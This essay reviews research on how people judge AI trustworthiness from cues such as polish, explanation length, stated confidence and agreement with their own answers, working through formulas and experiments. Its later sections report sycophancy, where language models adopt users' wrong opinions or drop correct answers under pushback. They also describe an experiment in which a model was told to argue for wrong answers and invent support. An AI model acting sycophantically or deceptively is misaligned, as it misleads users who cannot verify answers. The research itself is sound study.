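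Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, apply this idea to machines in their Trustworthiness Assessment Model. They take four conditions for an accurate judgement from the psychologist David Funder's work on how people judge personality. A cue must be relevant, meaning that it is related to the machine's actual trustworthiness. It must also be available to the user, who must detect it and give it the right weight. The app's error rate on letters in the landlord's language would be a highly relevant cue for the tenant. But the app's maker may never have measured it, the tenant may overlook the link to it, or she may read it and still give more weight to the app's handsome design.

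In this model, relevance means cue validity, or how strongly a cue is linked to accuracy. Trustworthiness also depends partly on the user's standards. In an example from Schlicker and colleagues, a novice might reasonably call a diagnostic system trustworthy at 85 percent accuracy, because she would do worse alone, while an expert might require 95 percent. This is the same comparison between the machine's accuracy and the user's own that was described earlier.

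### A cue with no validity

Suppose a man asks a chatbot 100 questions and cannot check the answers. Eighty of the answers are in polished prose, and 56 of those are correct. The other 20 are rough, and 14 of those are correct. Both groups are right 70 percent of the time, so polish is not a valid cue to accuracy. The man, who doesn't know this, accepts the polished answers and rejects the rough ones.

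| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Polished answers, which he accepts | 56 | 24 |
| Rough answers, which he rejects | 14 | 6 |

The user accepts 24 wrong answers and rejects 14 right ones. If we count case by case, as most current research does, a single cue has produced 24 instances of misuse and 14 of disuse. He would have done as well, on average, by accepting 80 answers at random.

If we judge his policy instead, he makes only one of these mistakes, depending on how well he would do alone. If he would get 40 percent of the questions right by himself, he should accept every answer and get 70 right. Under his rule, he gets 56 right by accepting the polished answers and about 8 by answering the other 20 questions himself, for a total of about 64, so his mistake is disuse of the rough answers. If he would get 80 percent right by himself, he should ignore the chatbot, and his mistake is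 misuse of the polished answers.

The general case takes a few lines of algebra. Let *a* be the share of correct answers that carry the cue and *b* the share of wrong answers that carry it. The user accepts an answer with probability *s* if it has the cue and *t* if it doesn't. He then accepts correct answers at the rate *t* + *a*(*s* − *t*) and wrong answers at the rate *t* + *b*(*s* − *t*). The difference between these rates, which is how well he separates right from wrong, is

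(*a* − *b*)(*s* − *t*).

The first factor is the cue's validity, and the second is how strongly the user responds to it. For polish, *a* is 56/70 and *b* is 24/30. Both equal 0.8, so the cue's validity is zero, and the product is zero however strongly he responds. A stronger response changes only how many answers he accepts. An experiment that finds people trust polished answers more has measured their response to polish. Finding out whether they were wrong to trust those answers more requires a separate measurement.

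Even a valid cue is sometimes not worth acting on. Suppose 60 of 80 polished answers and 10 of 20 rough ones are correct, so polish is a sign of accuracy. A user who would be right 40 percent of the time alone should still accept the rough answers, because half of them are correct. The cue becomes useful once the user has an alternative that is right more than half the time, such as a friend who knows the subject.

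### Cues in the output

Length is one of the few cues for which researchers have measured both how people respond to it and whether it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had three older language models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) answer exam or trivia questions and explain each answer at several lengths. In the main experiment, 179 people each read 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was correct. Most of them lacked the knowledge to answer the exam questions themselves, and the researchers told those who judged trivia answers not to look up the correct ones.

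The long explanations had a median length of between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest versions, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. To measure how well people could tell correct answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score .50. People scored .54 with long explanations and .57 with none, and the statistical analysis favoured there being no real difference.

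An explanation's length can be a useful sign of accuracy to a reader who can check the steps, since a longer explanation gives her more places to find a mistake. The readers in the study mostly couldn't check them. The researchers had also set the length by instructing the model, whether or not its answer was right, and any chatbot user can do the same by asking for more detail.

The same experiment varied stated confidence. Explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence followed this wording closely. Here too, the researchers' instructions determined the wording, so it had no built-in link with accuracy. Language models also assign a probability to each possible answer, which users normally don't see. These probabilities distinguished correct from incorrect answers with a score between .75 and .78, on the same scale where .50 is guessing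 and 1 is perfect. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about .59 or .60.

Steyvers and colleagues then reanalysed the data, keeping only the judgements where the wording matched the model's hidden probability. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy than it had been with ordinary explanations, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The phrase "I am not sure" was the same in both analyses, but it became useful in the second because it went with answers that were more likely to be wrong.

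Although the participants could recognize a doubtful answer, their own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. When they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions.

A confidence score is a more precise cue than a phrase, but users may not know how to act on it. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) had a machine-learning model help 1,224 people predict whether speed daters would want to see each other again. For the first 20 predictions, nobody learned whether the model was right. Some groups saw confidence scores between 50 and 80 percent, while others saw scores between 80 and 100 percent for the same predictions.

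Among people whose model was right on 11 of these 20 predictions, the higher scores raised the average belief that a prediction was correct by 7.2 percentage points. But people did not report more trust in the model, and the evidence that they followed it more often was weak. The researchers also told some people that the model had been 90 percent accurate in earlier tests and told others 60 percent. The higher figure raised belief by only 2.7 points, but it also raised reported trust, and people who had disagreed with the model switched to its prediction 5.5 points more often. Confidence scores would therefore have seemed to matter more than stated accuracy if the researchers had measured only belief, and less if they had measured only behaviour.

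The confidence scores in this experiment came from four real models. Over the 40 predictions, the correlation between confidence and correctness was .64 for one model and between .18 and .28 for the other three. All four models' scores appeared in the same format, so a user who saw "87 percent" could not tell how closely that model's confidence tracked its correctness.

Confident wording may also discourage people from looking for mistakes. Park, Deng and colleagues (*Critical or Compliant?*, 2025) showed each of 800 people one moral scenario with a picture, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had left out a necessary step, added a contradiction, or inserted an invented detail. They also randomly varied the tone, which was hedged ("perhaps", "might"), neutral, or confident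 ("clearly", "without doubt"). Participants reported whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

Confident wording cut the odds that someone reported an error by about 39 percent compared with neutral wording. A reader who would have reported an error half the time with neutral wording would report one about 38 percent of the time with confident wording. But the estimate includes people who read sound reasoning, and fewer error reports from them is an improvement. Confident wording may have made people less inclined to report errors at all, without making them worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning.

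Park and colleagues found no measurable effect of tone on agreement or reported trust, which seems to contradict the strong effect of wording that Steyvers and colleagues found. But participants in the Steyvers study saw 40 answers, some with "I am sure" and others with "I am not sure", and had to put a probability on each. Park and colleagues gave each person a single passage, with only some adverbs and phrases differing between versions, and asked about the system in general. People may notice stated confidence mainly when they can compare one answer with another.

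Fluency is harder to study by itself, but the altered reasoning provides some evidence, because reviewers judged that 97.5 percent of the passages still read coherently. Readers reported an error in 39 percent of the passages with a missing step, 69 percent of those with a contradiction, 66 percent of those with an invented detail, and about 16 percent of the sound passages. Coherent prose hid missing steps more than the other errors, because a missing step leaves nothing on the page to notice. Average trust was 3.23 out of 7 for sound reasoning, 2.86 for reasoning with a missing step, and 2.33 and 2.22 for the other two kinds of error.

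Readers have some reason to associate fluency with understanding, since students who don't understand a topic usually write about it badly. But a language model can write clearly about almost any topic and still be wrong, so its clear prose is much weaker evidence of understanding. Muddled prose may still be informative. If an app's translation of a letter turns to nonsense halfway down the page, the app probably couldn't read that part.

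Contradictions are similarly one-sided evidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT mentioned consistency as a reason for trusting it or not. A contradiction proves that something in the explanation is wrong, so this cue is somewhat valid even for a reader who knows nothing about the subject. But in the controlled experiment that followed, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. If a user read those 12 along with 12 contradiction-free explanations for correct answers, and rejected the three contradictory ones, 9 of the remaining 21 would still support wrong answers.

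### Cues in the interface

People may assume that a system with a well-designed interface or a famous logo is accurate. Schlicker and colleagues treat brand popularity as a cue with little relevance and are especially doubtful about human-like design. They cite earlier work which found that a human-like manner can increase trust, and they point out that a designer can give a system such a manner regardless of what it can do.

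Superficial cues indicate accuracy to the extent that companies that take care over design also take care over accuracy. This may be roughly true for a hospital device whose maker has spent years on both. It is less likely for translation apps, because a small firm can put an attractive interface on a translation engine it has barely tested. Two apps that look different can even use the same engine and therefore make the same mistakes.

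Some interfaces carry a warning that AI can make mistakes. In an experiment on health information, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that communicating risks lowered people's trust in language models. Their confidence in their decisions about whether to rely on the information was fairly high and about the same in all five conditions. A warning that appears beside every answer cannot help users tell good answers from bad ones, because *a* and *b* in the formula above are both 1. It can still help users who trust the system too much overall, but they will need another cue to know which answers to doubt.

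### Cues in the situation

An alarm's silence can be strong evidence of safety. In 100,000 cases, the hazard detector described earlier stays silent in 5 hazardous ones and 97,902 safe ones, so when it is silent, the chance of a hazard is about 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. But this holds only while the detector works. If a power cut stops both the market gardener's boiler and her alarm, the alarm will stay silent while her seedlings freeze. The tenant's app cannot detect that it has dropped a "not", so the absence of an error message is no evidence that the translation is free of this mistake.

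A run of translations without apparent problems is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. An app that is right 95 percent of the time will translate five letters in a row correctly 77 percent of the time, but one that is right only 70 percent of the time will still do so about 17 percent of the time. The tenant also doesn't know that all five translations were correct. She knows only that nothing has gone wrong yet, which would also be true if the app had misstated a deadline that is still six months away. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that lay people give a few personal experiences with a system more weight than the results of large-scale tests.

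Schlicker and colleagues call other people's use of a machine a secondary cue, because it comes from somebody else's assessment and not from the machine. Certificates, reviews and a colleague's recommendation are also secondary cues. They save effort, and a user who lacks the expertise to test a system may have no better option than to follow someone who has. But secondary cues can mislead. The source may be dishonest, as Volkswagen was when it supplied fraudulent emissions data. A colleague may recommend a system she has never checked, or a manufacturer may publish only one measure of performance. If ten people in an office use an app because they have seen each other using it, their use is no better evidence that the app is accurate than one person's would be.

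A recommendation that is accurate for the person who gives it can also be wrong for the person who follows it. Schlicker and colleagues imagine a system that classifies melanoma, a skin cancer, with 95 percent accuracy on light skin and 80 percent on dark skin. Two friends might both require 90 percent. If the one with light skin truthfully says that the system meets her standard, her friend with dark skin may wrongly conclude that it meets his.

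Asking people to correct a system can affect how accurate it seems to them. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, had 153 people review 90 images in which an AI system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had prepared the boxes by hand, with errors in 18 of the images. Depending on the group, accuracy rose from 70 to 90 percent over three rounds, stayed at 80 percent, or fell from 90 to 70 percent. In half of the conditions, people only marked each image as right or wrong. In the other half, they also fixed the boxes, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from their corrections.

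People who made corrections gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and reported less trust in it, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. The effects were small, accounting for about 3.5 percent of the variation in estimated accuracy and 5 percent of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people remembered the errors better because they had spent time fixing them.

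*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) followed this up with three experiments in which the system's accuracy stayed at 80 percent. The first, with 107 people and some of the 2020 data, used the face images again and separated the act of correcting from the belief that the system was learning. The belief made no difference. People who corrected the boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed over time than people who only marked images as right or wrong. But the difference in estimated accuracy between the two groups just missed statistical significance, and their trust did not differ significantly.

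In the second and third experiments, 144 online workers and 94 people from a university computer science department reviewed a program that classified textbook passages as history or computer science. The program also listed the five words that most influenced each classification. Some people corrected these lists, some corrected only the classifications, and some gave the program no feedback. These differences in feedback had no detectable effect on perceived accuracy or trust. All three groups thought the program became more accurate, although it did not.

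The 2026 abstract overstates these results. According to the abstract, corrections lowered both trust and perceived accuracy on the objective task whether or not the system improved, but only the 2020 experiment varied accuracy and found both effects. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that corrections did less harm in the text experiments because the choice of important words is partly a matter of opinion, whereas a face is either in the box or not. That is plausible, but the two tasks also differed in other ways, including how much explanation the system gave. The researchers acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity directly.

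In these experiments, a request for corrections was unrelated to the system's accuracy, because the researchers decided at random which participants would make corrections. Outside the laboratory, such a request may indicate something about accuracy, for example if developers ask for corrections mainly while a system is new. The effect also probably does not extend to users who cannot verify answers. Everyone in the face experiments could see where the faces were, but the tenant cannot tell when a translation is wrong, so she cannot correct it.

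### When cues are the best evidence a user has

There is a good case that faulting the tenant for judging the app by cues is unfair, since she has nothing else. All evidence about a machine, even a careful independent test, reaches its user as some kind of cue, and a user who ignored every cue would have to treat all machines and all answers alike. The reanalysis by Steyvers and colleagues also shows that people can make good use of a few words at the start of an answer if those words correlate with accuracy. The traffic-light ratings in the physicians' follow-up trial seem to have helped in the same way.

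Even the best available cue can be worthless. The man with the chatbot had only polish to go on, and he would have done better to accept all the answers or none, depending on how well he could do by himself. He could not know this, because estimating a cue's validity requires a set of answers known to be right or wrong, which a user who cannot verify answers lacks. The maker of the chatbot, or an independent tester with an answer key, could measure the validity of polish or of a confidence score and publish it. Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment with four models suggests that they would have to repeat the measurement for new models, and they might also have to repeat it after companies learn which cues users look for.

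It is also unclear how well the measured effects describe everyday use. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that controlled studies establish the effects of particular cues, whereas users meet cues in combination. A single answer may be long, fluent, hedged and full of citations. Researchers who read the conversation can see what the user typed next, but usually not what she believed or did.

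A user who doesn't know how valid a cue is can still use it fairly safely to decide which answers to verify. Suppose the tenant has 100 translated letters and can afford to have a professional check 20 of them. As with the chatbot's answers, 80 are polished and 20 are rough, and 30% of each group are wrong. If she sends the 20 rough ones, the professional will find 6 errors, the same number she could expect from 20 letters chosen at random. If rough translations are instead wrong half the time, the professional will find 10. She risks doing worse than chance only if rough translations are more accurate than polished ones. Using the cue is much more dangerous if she had planned to have all 100 letters checked and cancels the checks on the 80 polished ones because they read well. She would then miss 24 errors.

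## Agreement with one's own answer as a sign of accuracy

Users who have their own answer to a question can compare it with the machine's. For example, a coin collector might use an app that judges from a photograph whether a coin is genuine or forged. She cannot afford to send every coin to a laboratory, but she examines each one and forms a view before opening the app. If the app agrees with her about nearly every coin, she will probably conclude that it is accurate. Under some conditions she would be right, because agreement, unlike a polished presentation, can be a valid sign of accuracy.

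### What agreement can show

Let *h* be the probability that the collector is right about a coin and *r* the probability that the app is right. Assume that their errors are independent, meaning that the app is no more likely to be wrong about the coins that fool her than about any others. On a yes-or-no question they agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to give. The agreement rate is therefore

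*A* = *hr* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*),

and solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*A* − (1 − *h*)) / (2*h* − 1).

If she is right about 80 coins in 100 and the app agrees with her on 74 of them, she can estimate the app's accuracy without laboratory reports as *r* = (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9.

She should not mistake the agreement rate for the app's accuracy, because she is the one who is wrong on 18 of the 26 coins they disagree on. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, point out that a person who reads agreement as accuracy will underestimate a good advisor unless she never makes mistakes herself. Even a perfect app would agree with this collector on only 80 coins in 100. If an app agrees with her on 95, either she is better than she thinks or the app shares some of her errors.

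Agreement also helps her with individual coins. She and the app are both right on 72 coins in 100 and both wrong on 2, so when they agree, they are right 97 percent of the time. When they disagree, the app is right more than twice as often as she is.

Agreement gives a less reliable estimate of accuracy when the user is often wrong. With 50 coins, luck will often shift the agreement rate by 6 or 7 percentage points. The formula divides that error by 2*h* − 1, so the collector's estimate of the app's accuracy will often be off by about 10 points. For a user who is right 60 percent of the time, it will often be off by about 35. If the user is right only half the time (*h* = 0.5), the agreement rate is 50 percent however accurate the machine is. This would happen if the tenant guessed whether her lease renews automatically, because an excellent app and a useless one would each match her guesses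 half the time.

Agreement is better evidence of accuracy when a question has many possible answers. If the collector and the app each have to name the mint that struck a coin, they will rarely happen to choose the same wrong mint, so their rate of agreement, *A*, is close to *hr*, the product of their accuracy rates. A collector who is right only half the time and sees 45 percent agreement can then infer that the app is right about 90 percent of the time.

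### Overconfidence and shared errors

The formula requires the user's real accuracy, but she can only estimate it. A collector who is right 60 percent of the time may believe she is right 95 percent of the time. An app that is right 90 percent of the time will agree with her on about 58 coins in 100. She calculates (0.58 − 0.05) / 0.9 and concludes that the app is right about 59 percent of the time. She has attributed her own mistakes to the app, and she will probably stop using it even though it is far more accurate than she is.

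An app that repeated her answers would agree with her about every coin, so it would look perfect to her, but it would be right only 60 percent of the time.

An app can share her errors without copying her. If its makers trained it on other collectors' verdicts, it may have learned to accept the forgeries that fool collectors in general. Even a small overlap in errors can inflate her estimate of the app's accuracy. Suppose a collector and an app each judge 80 of 100 coins correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4 coins and they would agree on 68. If both are wrong on 9 instead, they agree on 78, and the formula puts the app's accuracy at 97 percent, which is 17 points too high.

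### Experiments with machine-learning models

Lu and Yin (2021) describe their study, *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, as the first systematic test of whether people judge machine-learning models by how much the models agree with their own answers. They recruited 301 online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. For each case, participants read 22 facts about the dater and the date, made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. They never learned which predictions were right.

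In a pilot study, people had answered the first 20 cases confidently and mostly in the same way. The majority answer was right in 14 cases and wrong in 6. The researchers wrote the model's predictions themselves, varying how often they matched the majority answer (40, 70 or 100 percent of cases) but keeping their accuracy at 70 percent. The model's predictions matched the participants' own predictions in 45, 67 and 90 percent of cases, respectively. Everyone then saw the same model predictions, again 70 percent correct, for ten cases that people in the pilot had felt unsure about.

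On those last ten cases, people who had experienced high agreement relied on the model more than people who had experienced low agreement. Their final answers matched the model's more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, and they switched to its answer after disagreeing with it more often, by about half a standard deviation. They relied on it more both when it was right and when it was wrong. They also judged it to be more accurate, competent and reliable.

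Participants came to rely most on the model that always agreed with the majority, even though it made all six of the majority's mistakes and so could not have corrected any of them. The model that agreed with the majority 40 percent of the time was right in all six of those cases, but wrong in six others.

The experiment shows that agreement changed how much people relied on models of equal accuracy, but not that the high-agreement group relied on the model too much. The model was right in 70 percent of the hard cases, and people who would have done worse alone gained by following it. By that standard, the low-agreement group may have been the one that made a mistake, by relying too little on a useful model.

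In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases how accurate the model had been. The model's accuracy and its planned agreement with the majority were each either 50 or 80 percent. Once people knew the accuracy, it clearly affected how much they relied on the model, while agreement had no clear effect.

Among people who learned that the model was 80 percent accurate, those who had agreed with it more often seemed to rely on it slightly less, although the difference was not statistically significant. Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with an accurate model began to doubt themselves. The formula supports this, because someone who knows the model's accuracy, *r*, can calculate her own accuracy, *h*, from how often they agree. If the model is right 80 percent of the time and agrees with her half the time, she is right half the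 time and should follow it. If it agrees with her 80 percent of the time, she is always right and doesn't need it. If the model is right only half the time, she can't infer her own accuracy from agreement, and among people who learned that the model was 50 percent accurate, agreement made little difference to reliance.

Here too, people's trust in the model did not match their reliance on it. People who knew the model was 80 percent accurate still rated it as more competent and reliable if it had agreed with them more, but they did not follow it more often.

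The third experiment tested whether people's confidence when they agree or disagree with a model affects how much they rely on it. The 402 participants received no information about the model's accuracy. They began with 12 cases, and the model agreed with the majority in eight and disagreed in four. The researchers varied whether people were likely to feel confident about six of the agreements and about all four disagreements. They expected confident agreements to increase reliance and confident disagreements to reduce it.

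Neither prediction held in general. Confident disagreements reduced reliance only among people who had mostly agreed with the model on cases they felt sure about, and made no measurable difference among those who had mostly agreed with it on cases they were unsure about. The latter group also tended to rate their own accuracy lower. Lu and Yin worry that users who doubt their own ability may not be alarmed enough when a machine contradicts something they do know.

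Support for that worry is fairly weak. Actual agreement differed between the groups, so the researchers excluded the 94 people who had agreed with the model in more than eight cases. Excluding people based on what they did after random assignment can bring back the differences between groups that random assignment is meant to prevent.

### Advice from people

Pescetelli and Yeung had already proposed that people judge human advisors by whether the advisors agree with them, giving more weight to cases in which they feel sure of their own answer. In their experiments, two boxes of dots appeared for about a sixth of a second. Participants said which box held more dots and how confident they were, received advice from one of several simulated advisors, and could then revise their answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants' first answers were right about 70 percent of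 the time. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

In the first experiment, with 46 people, some advisors were right 80 percent of the time and others 60 percent, and their errors were independent of the participant's. By the formula, the more accurate advisors would agree with a participant about 62 percent of the time and the less accurate ones about 54 percent. That is a small difference to notice over 500 trials with four advisors in random order, but the more accurate advisors still had more influence on people's answers, even without feedback.

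Confidence may explain how people managed this. If a participant is right with probability *h*, the difference in how often two advisors agree with her is 2*h* − 1 times the difference in their accuracy. The better advisors would agree with her 16 points more often than the worse ones on answers she gets right 90 percent of the time, but only 2 points more often on answers she gets right 55 percent of the time. She therefore learns most about an advisor from the questions she is most likely to get right, so it makes sense to give more weight to her confident answers if confidence goes with accuracy. Doing so would have misled her in the six speed-dating cases in which most people were confident and wrong.

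In the second experiment, the advisors' errors depended on the participant's. The advisors were right either 80 or 60 percent of the time and, separately, agreed with the participant either 80 or 60 percent of the time. One advisor was right only 60 percent of the time but agreed 80 percent of the time, because it backed about five in six of the participant's wrong answers. Without feedback, another group of 23 people rated the agreeable advisors as more competent, and the advisors' accuracy had no detectable effect on these ratings. Accuracy did affect how far the advice changed people's answers, but agreement had a larger effect. With feedback, accuracy had the larger effect on both measures, though people still somewhat favored advisors who agreed with them.

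The third experiment compared three advisors with the same accuracy and the same overall rate of agreement with participants. When participants were right, one advisor agreed more often if they were confident, another agreed more often if they were unsure, and the third agreed equally often either way. Without feedback, participants gave the highest ratings to the advisor who agreed more with their confident answers. With feedback, they rated that advisor below the one who agreed more when they were unsure, who gave them more new information. Each group had only about 24 people, and without feedback the top-rated advisor was clearly ahead of the neutral advisor but not the other one.

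Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated populations in which each member judged the others by confident agreement. When feedback was scarce, members came to trust those who shared their bias. These biases persisted if members also chose their advisors by trust, but faded if members consulted one another at random. The simulation shows what this strategy could lead to, but not how often real groups behave this way.

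### Confidence without evidence

Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, found much less effect on reliance. Their 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. Ten of the first 15 cases were hard, and in those the researchers switched between two equally accurate models so that the prediction shown matched the participant's own in nine, five or one of the ten. Only some participants learned the true outcomes.

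Earlier agreement had little effect on how often people followed the model in 15 later cases. It made people more confident in their own ability to predict, but only if they had not learned the outcomes. On a five-point scale, their confidence was 0.38 points higher with five matches than with one, and perhaps another 0.17 points higher with nine.

This confidence was unwarranted, because the number of matches in the hard cases depended on a participant's experimental group and not on whether she was right. Participants were right in only about 45 percent of these cases. When someone does no better than a coin toss, agreement is almost no evidence of the machine's accuracy, so people who did not let it affect their reliance were behaving sensibly. Lu and Yin had varied agreement on cases that people felt sure about, where it seems to be better evidence, which may explain why their results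 differ.

Two other differences could have weakened the effect on reliance. Fogliato and colleagues told participants that the model was well calibrated, and in the second speed-dating experiment, information about performance had already replaced agreement as the basis for reliance. They also excluded 369 of their 862 recruits for failing attention checks, which left an average of fewer than 30 people in each of 18 conditions.

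### Language models that agree with their users

The models in these studies made their predictions without information about the user's opinion, although the researchers sometimes chose which predictions to show. Users often mention their opinion when they ask a language model a question, and the model may adopt that opinion even if it is wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarizes several measurements of it. In one study, a remark such as "I believe the answer is X" led models from seven families to agree with a wrong answer 63.7 percent of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 percent. In another, models abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one in 14.7 percent of cases after the user disagreed.

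Sycophancy can lower a machine's accuracy while raising the user's estimate of it. For example, a coin collector might be right 60 percent of the time but believe she is right 95 percent of the time, while her app is right 90 percent of the time. If the app starts repeating her opinion on a random half of the coins, its accuracy falls to 75 percent, but its agreement with her rises from 58 to 79 percent, and her estimate of its accuracy rises from 59 to 82 percent.

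*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides some direct evidence that people trust agreeable language models more. Participants expressed more confidence in a sycophantic model's capability, reliability and integrity. Their greater confidence in its integrity suggests that users do not treat agreement only as a sign of accuracy, and they may also like being told that they are right.

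Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one language model, GPT-5.4-mini, different sets of instructions. An "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good argument. Two sycophantic versions were told to agree and validate, one mildly and one strongly, and an ordinary version got no such instructions. The instructions made little difference on a general knowledge test without user pressure, where all four versions scored between 53 and 54.4 percent. They made a much larger difference when a simulated user argued repeatedly for a wrong answer. The objective version then finished with 81.9 percent correct, the ordinary one with 59.6 percent and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7 percent.

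Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions. Average trust in the objective version was 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version. Participants did not trust the sycophantic versions significantly more than the ordinary one, possibly because the ordinary version was already agreeable. On tests where a neutral model would match the user's stated view half the time, the ordinary version matched it in 72 to 80 percent of cases.

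These results don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the policy questions have no accepted answer and Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and trust in separate tasks. The objective version also differed in tone, and participants rated it less respectful, so they may have disliked its tone rather than its disagreement with them.

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) varied a model's manner and its agreement with users separately in an experiment with 224 people. Agreeing with users' opinions raised their trust when the model's manner was neutral but lowered it when the model was full of compliments, apparently because it then seemed less authentic. People may discount agreement when they can see another reason for it, such as a wish to please, but polite agreement without flattery doesn't show them such a reason.

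The collector can keep the app from simply repeating her opinion by asking "Is this coin genuine?" instead of "This looks genuine to me, doesn't it?" The app may still accept the same forgeries as she does if it was trained on the judgments of collectors who make the same mistakes.

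## What users learn with and without feedback

The coin collector could learn something about her app from how often it agreed with her. The tenant has no answers of her own to compare with her app's, and knows only that she has used it for forty letters without trouble so far. That experience can correct misplaced trust only if she notices the app's mistakes. If the app dropped a "not" from the ninth letter and nothing has come of it yet, she counts that letter as a success.

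A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *r* be the probability that the machine is right, *e* the share of its wrong answers that the user recognizes as wrong, and *g* the share of its right answers that she mistakes for wrong ones. The machine will then seem to her to be right at the rate

*r*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *e*) = (1 − *e*) + *r*(*e* − *g*).

The difference in accuracy that a user perceives between two machines is the real difference multiplied by *e* − *g*. Suppose the tenant never mistakes a right translation for a wrong one but notices only one mistake in ten. An app that is right 95 percent of the time will seem right 99.5 percent of the time, and one that is right 70 percent of the time will seem right 97 percent. Over forty letters, the worse app will make about 12 mistakes, and there is a 30 percent chance that she notices none of them. Another thousand letters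 would only make her estimate settle more firmly on 97 percent.

A more careful user could count a letter that caused no trouble as an unknown instead of a success. That would keep her from overrating the app, but she still wouldn't know its accuracy. If she noticed one mistake in forty letters, the app could have made only that mistake, or it could have made ten.

When users get feedback on every answer, *e* is 1 and *g* is 0, so the machine's apparent accuracy differs from its real accuracy only by chance.

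### Five conversations with an advisor

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people learn about a language model with and without feedback. In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The students got 49 percent right, no better than guessing. Each then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", which was in fact GPT-4.5, and could change the answer after each conversation.

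The researchers told the advisor model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. They told the students only that the advisor might not always be correct and that they should think critically. The first four conversations covered questions the student had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. Depending on the student's group, the advisor argued for the right answer in all four, in two or in none. The fifth conversation covered a question the student felt unsure about, and the advisor always argued against the student's answer, whether it was right or wrong. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer.

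Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 other students who never learned the correct answers. The two experiments took place at different times, so their participants may have differed. In Experiment 3, the researchers therefore randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. They dropped the advisor that was right half the time. They also changed the last question to the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 percent on average), and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. About half of these students had no conversations and instead saw a single line that named the "correct" answer without giving a reason.

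The table shows how many students adopted the advisor's answer to the last question.

| Advisor's record in the first four rounds | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsure students, conversation (Experiments 1 and 2)** | | |
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Never right | 61% | 89% |
| **Confident and correct students, conversation (Experiment 3)** | | |
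| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Never right | 21% | 48% |
| **Confident and correct students, one-line hint (Experiment 3)** | | |
| Always right | 25% | 19% |
| Never right | 6% | 16% |

Students who received feedback followed an advisor with a perfect record far more often than one that had always been wrong, but the record made no detectable difference when students received no feedback. In Experiment 3, the always-wrong advisor persuaded somewhat more of the students without feedback than the always-right one did, although that difference could easily be chance.

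A switching rate of 89 percent does not by itself indicate misuse. On the last question in Experiments 1 and 2, the student and the advisor each had an even chance of being right, so switching did not lower a student's expected accuracy. Students without feedback also had little reason to rate the advisor below themselves. But students in Experiment 1 who had just seen the advisor get four out of four questions wrong had reason to trust it less, and 61 percent of them still switched. Some would have switched anyway, because people who are unsure of an answer often change it. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40 percent would switch by chance.

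In Experiment 3, all of the students started with the right answer, so every switch did harm. The harm was worse when the advisor had a good record. Students who had learned that the advisor was right four times out of four gave up a correct answer 67 percent of the time. They had generalized sensibly from the evidence they had, and the researchers had arranged for the advisor to be wrong on the next case, so it would be harsh to call this a failure to learn.

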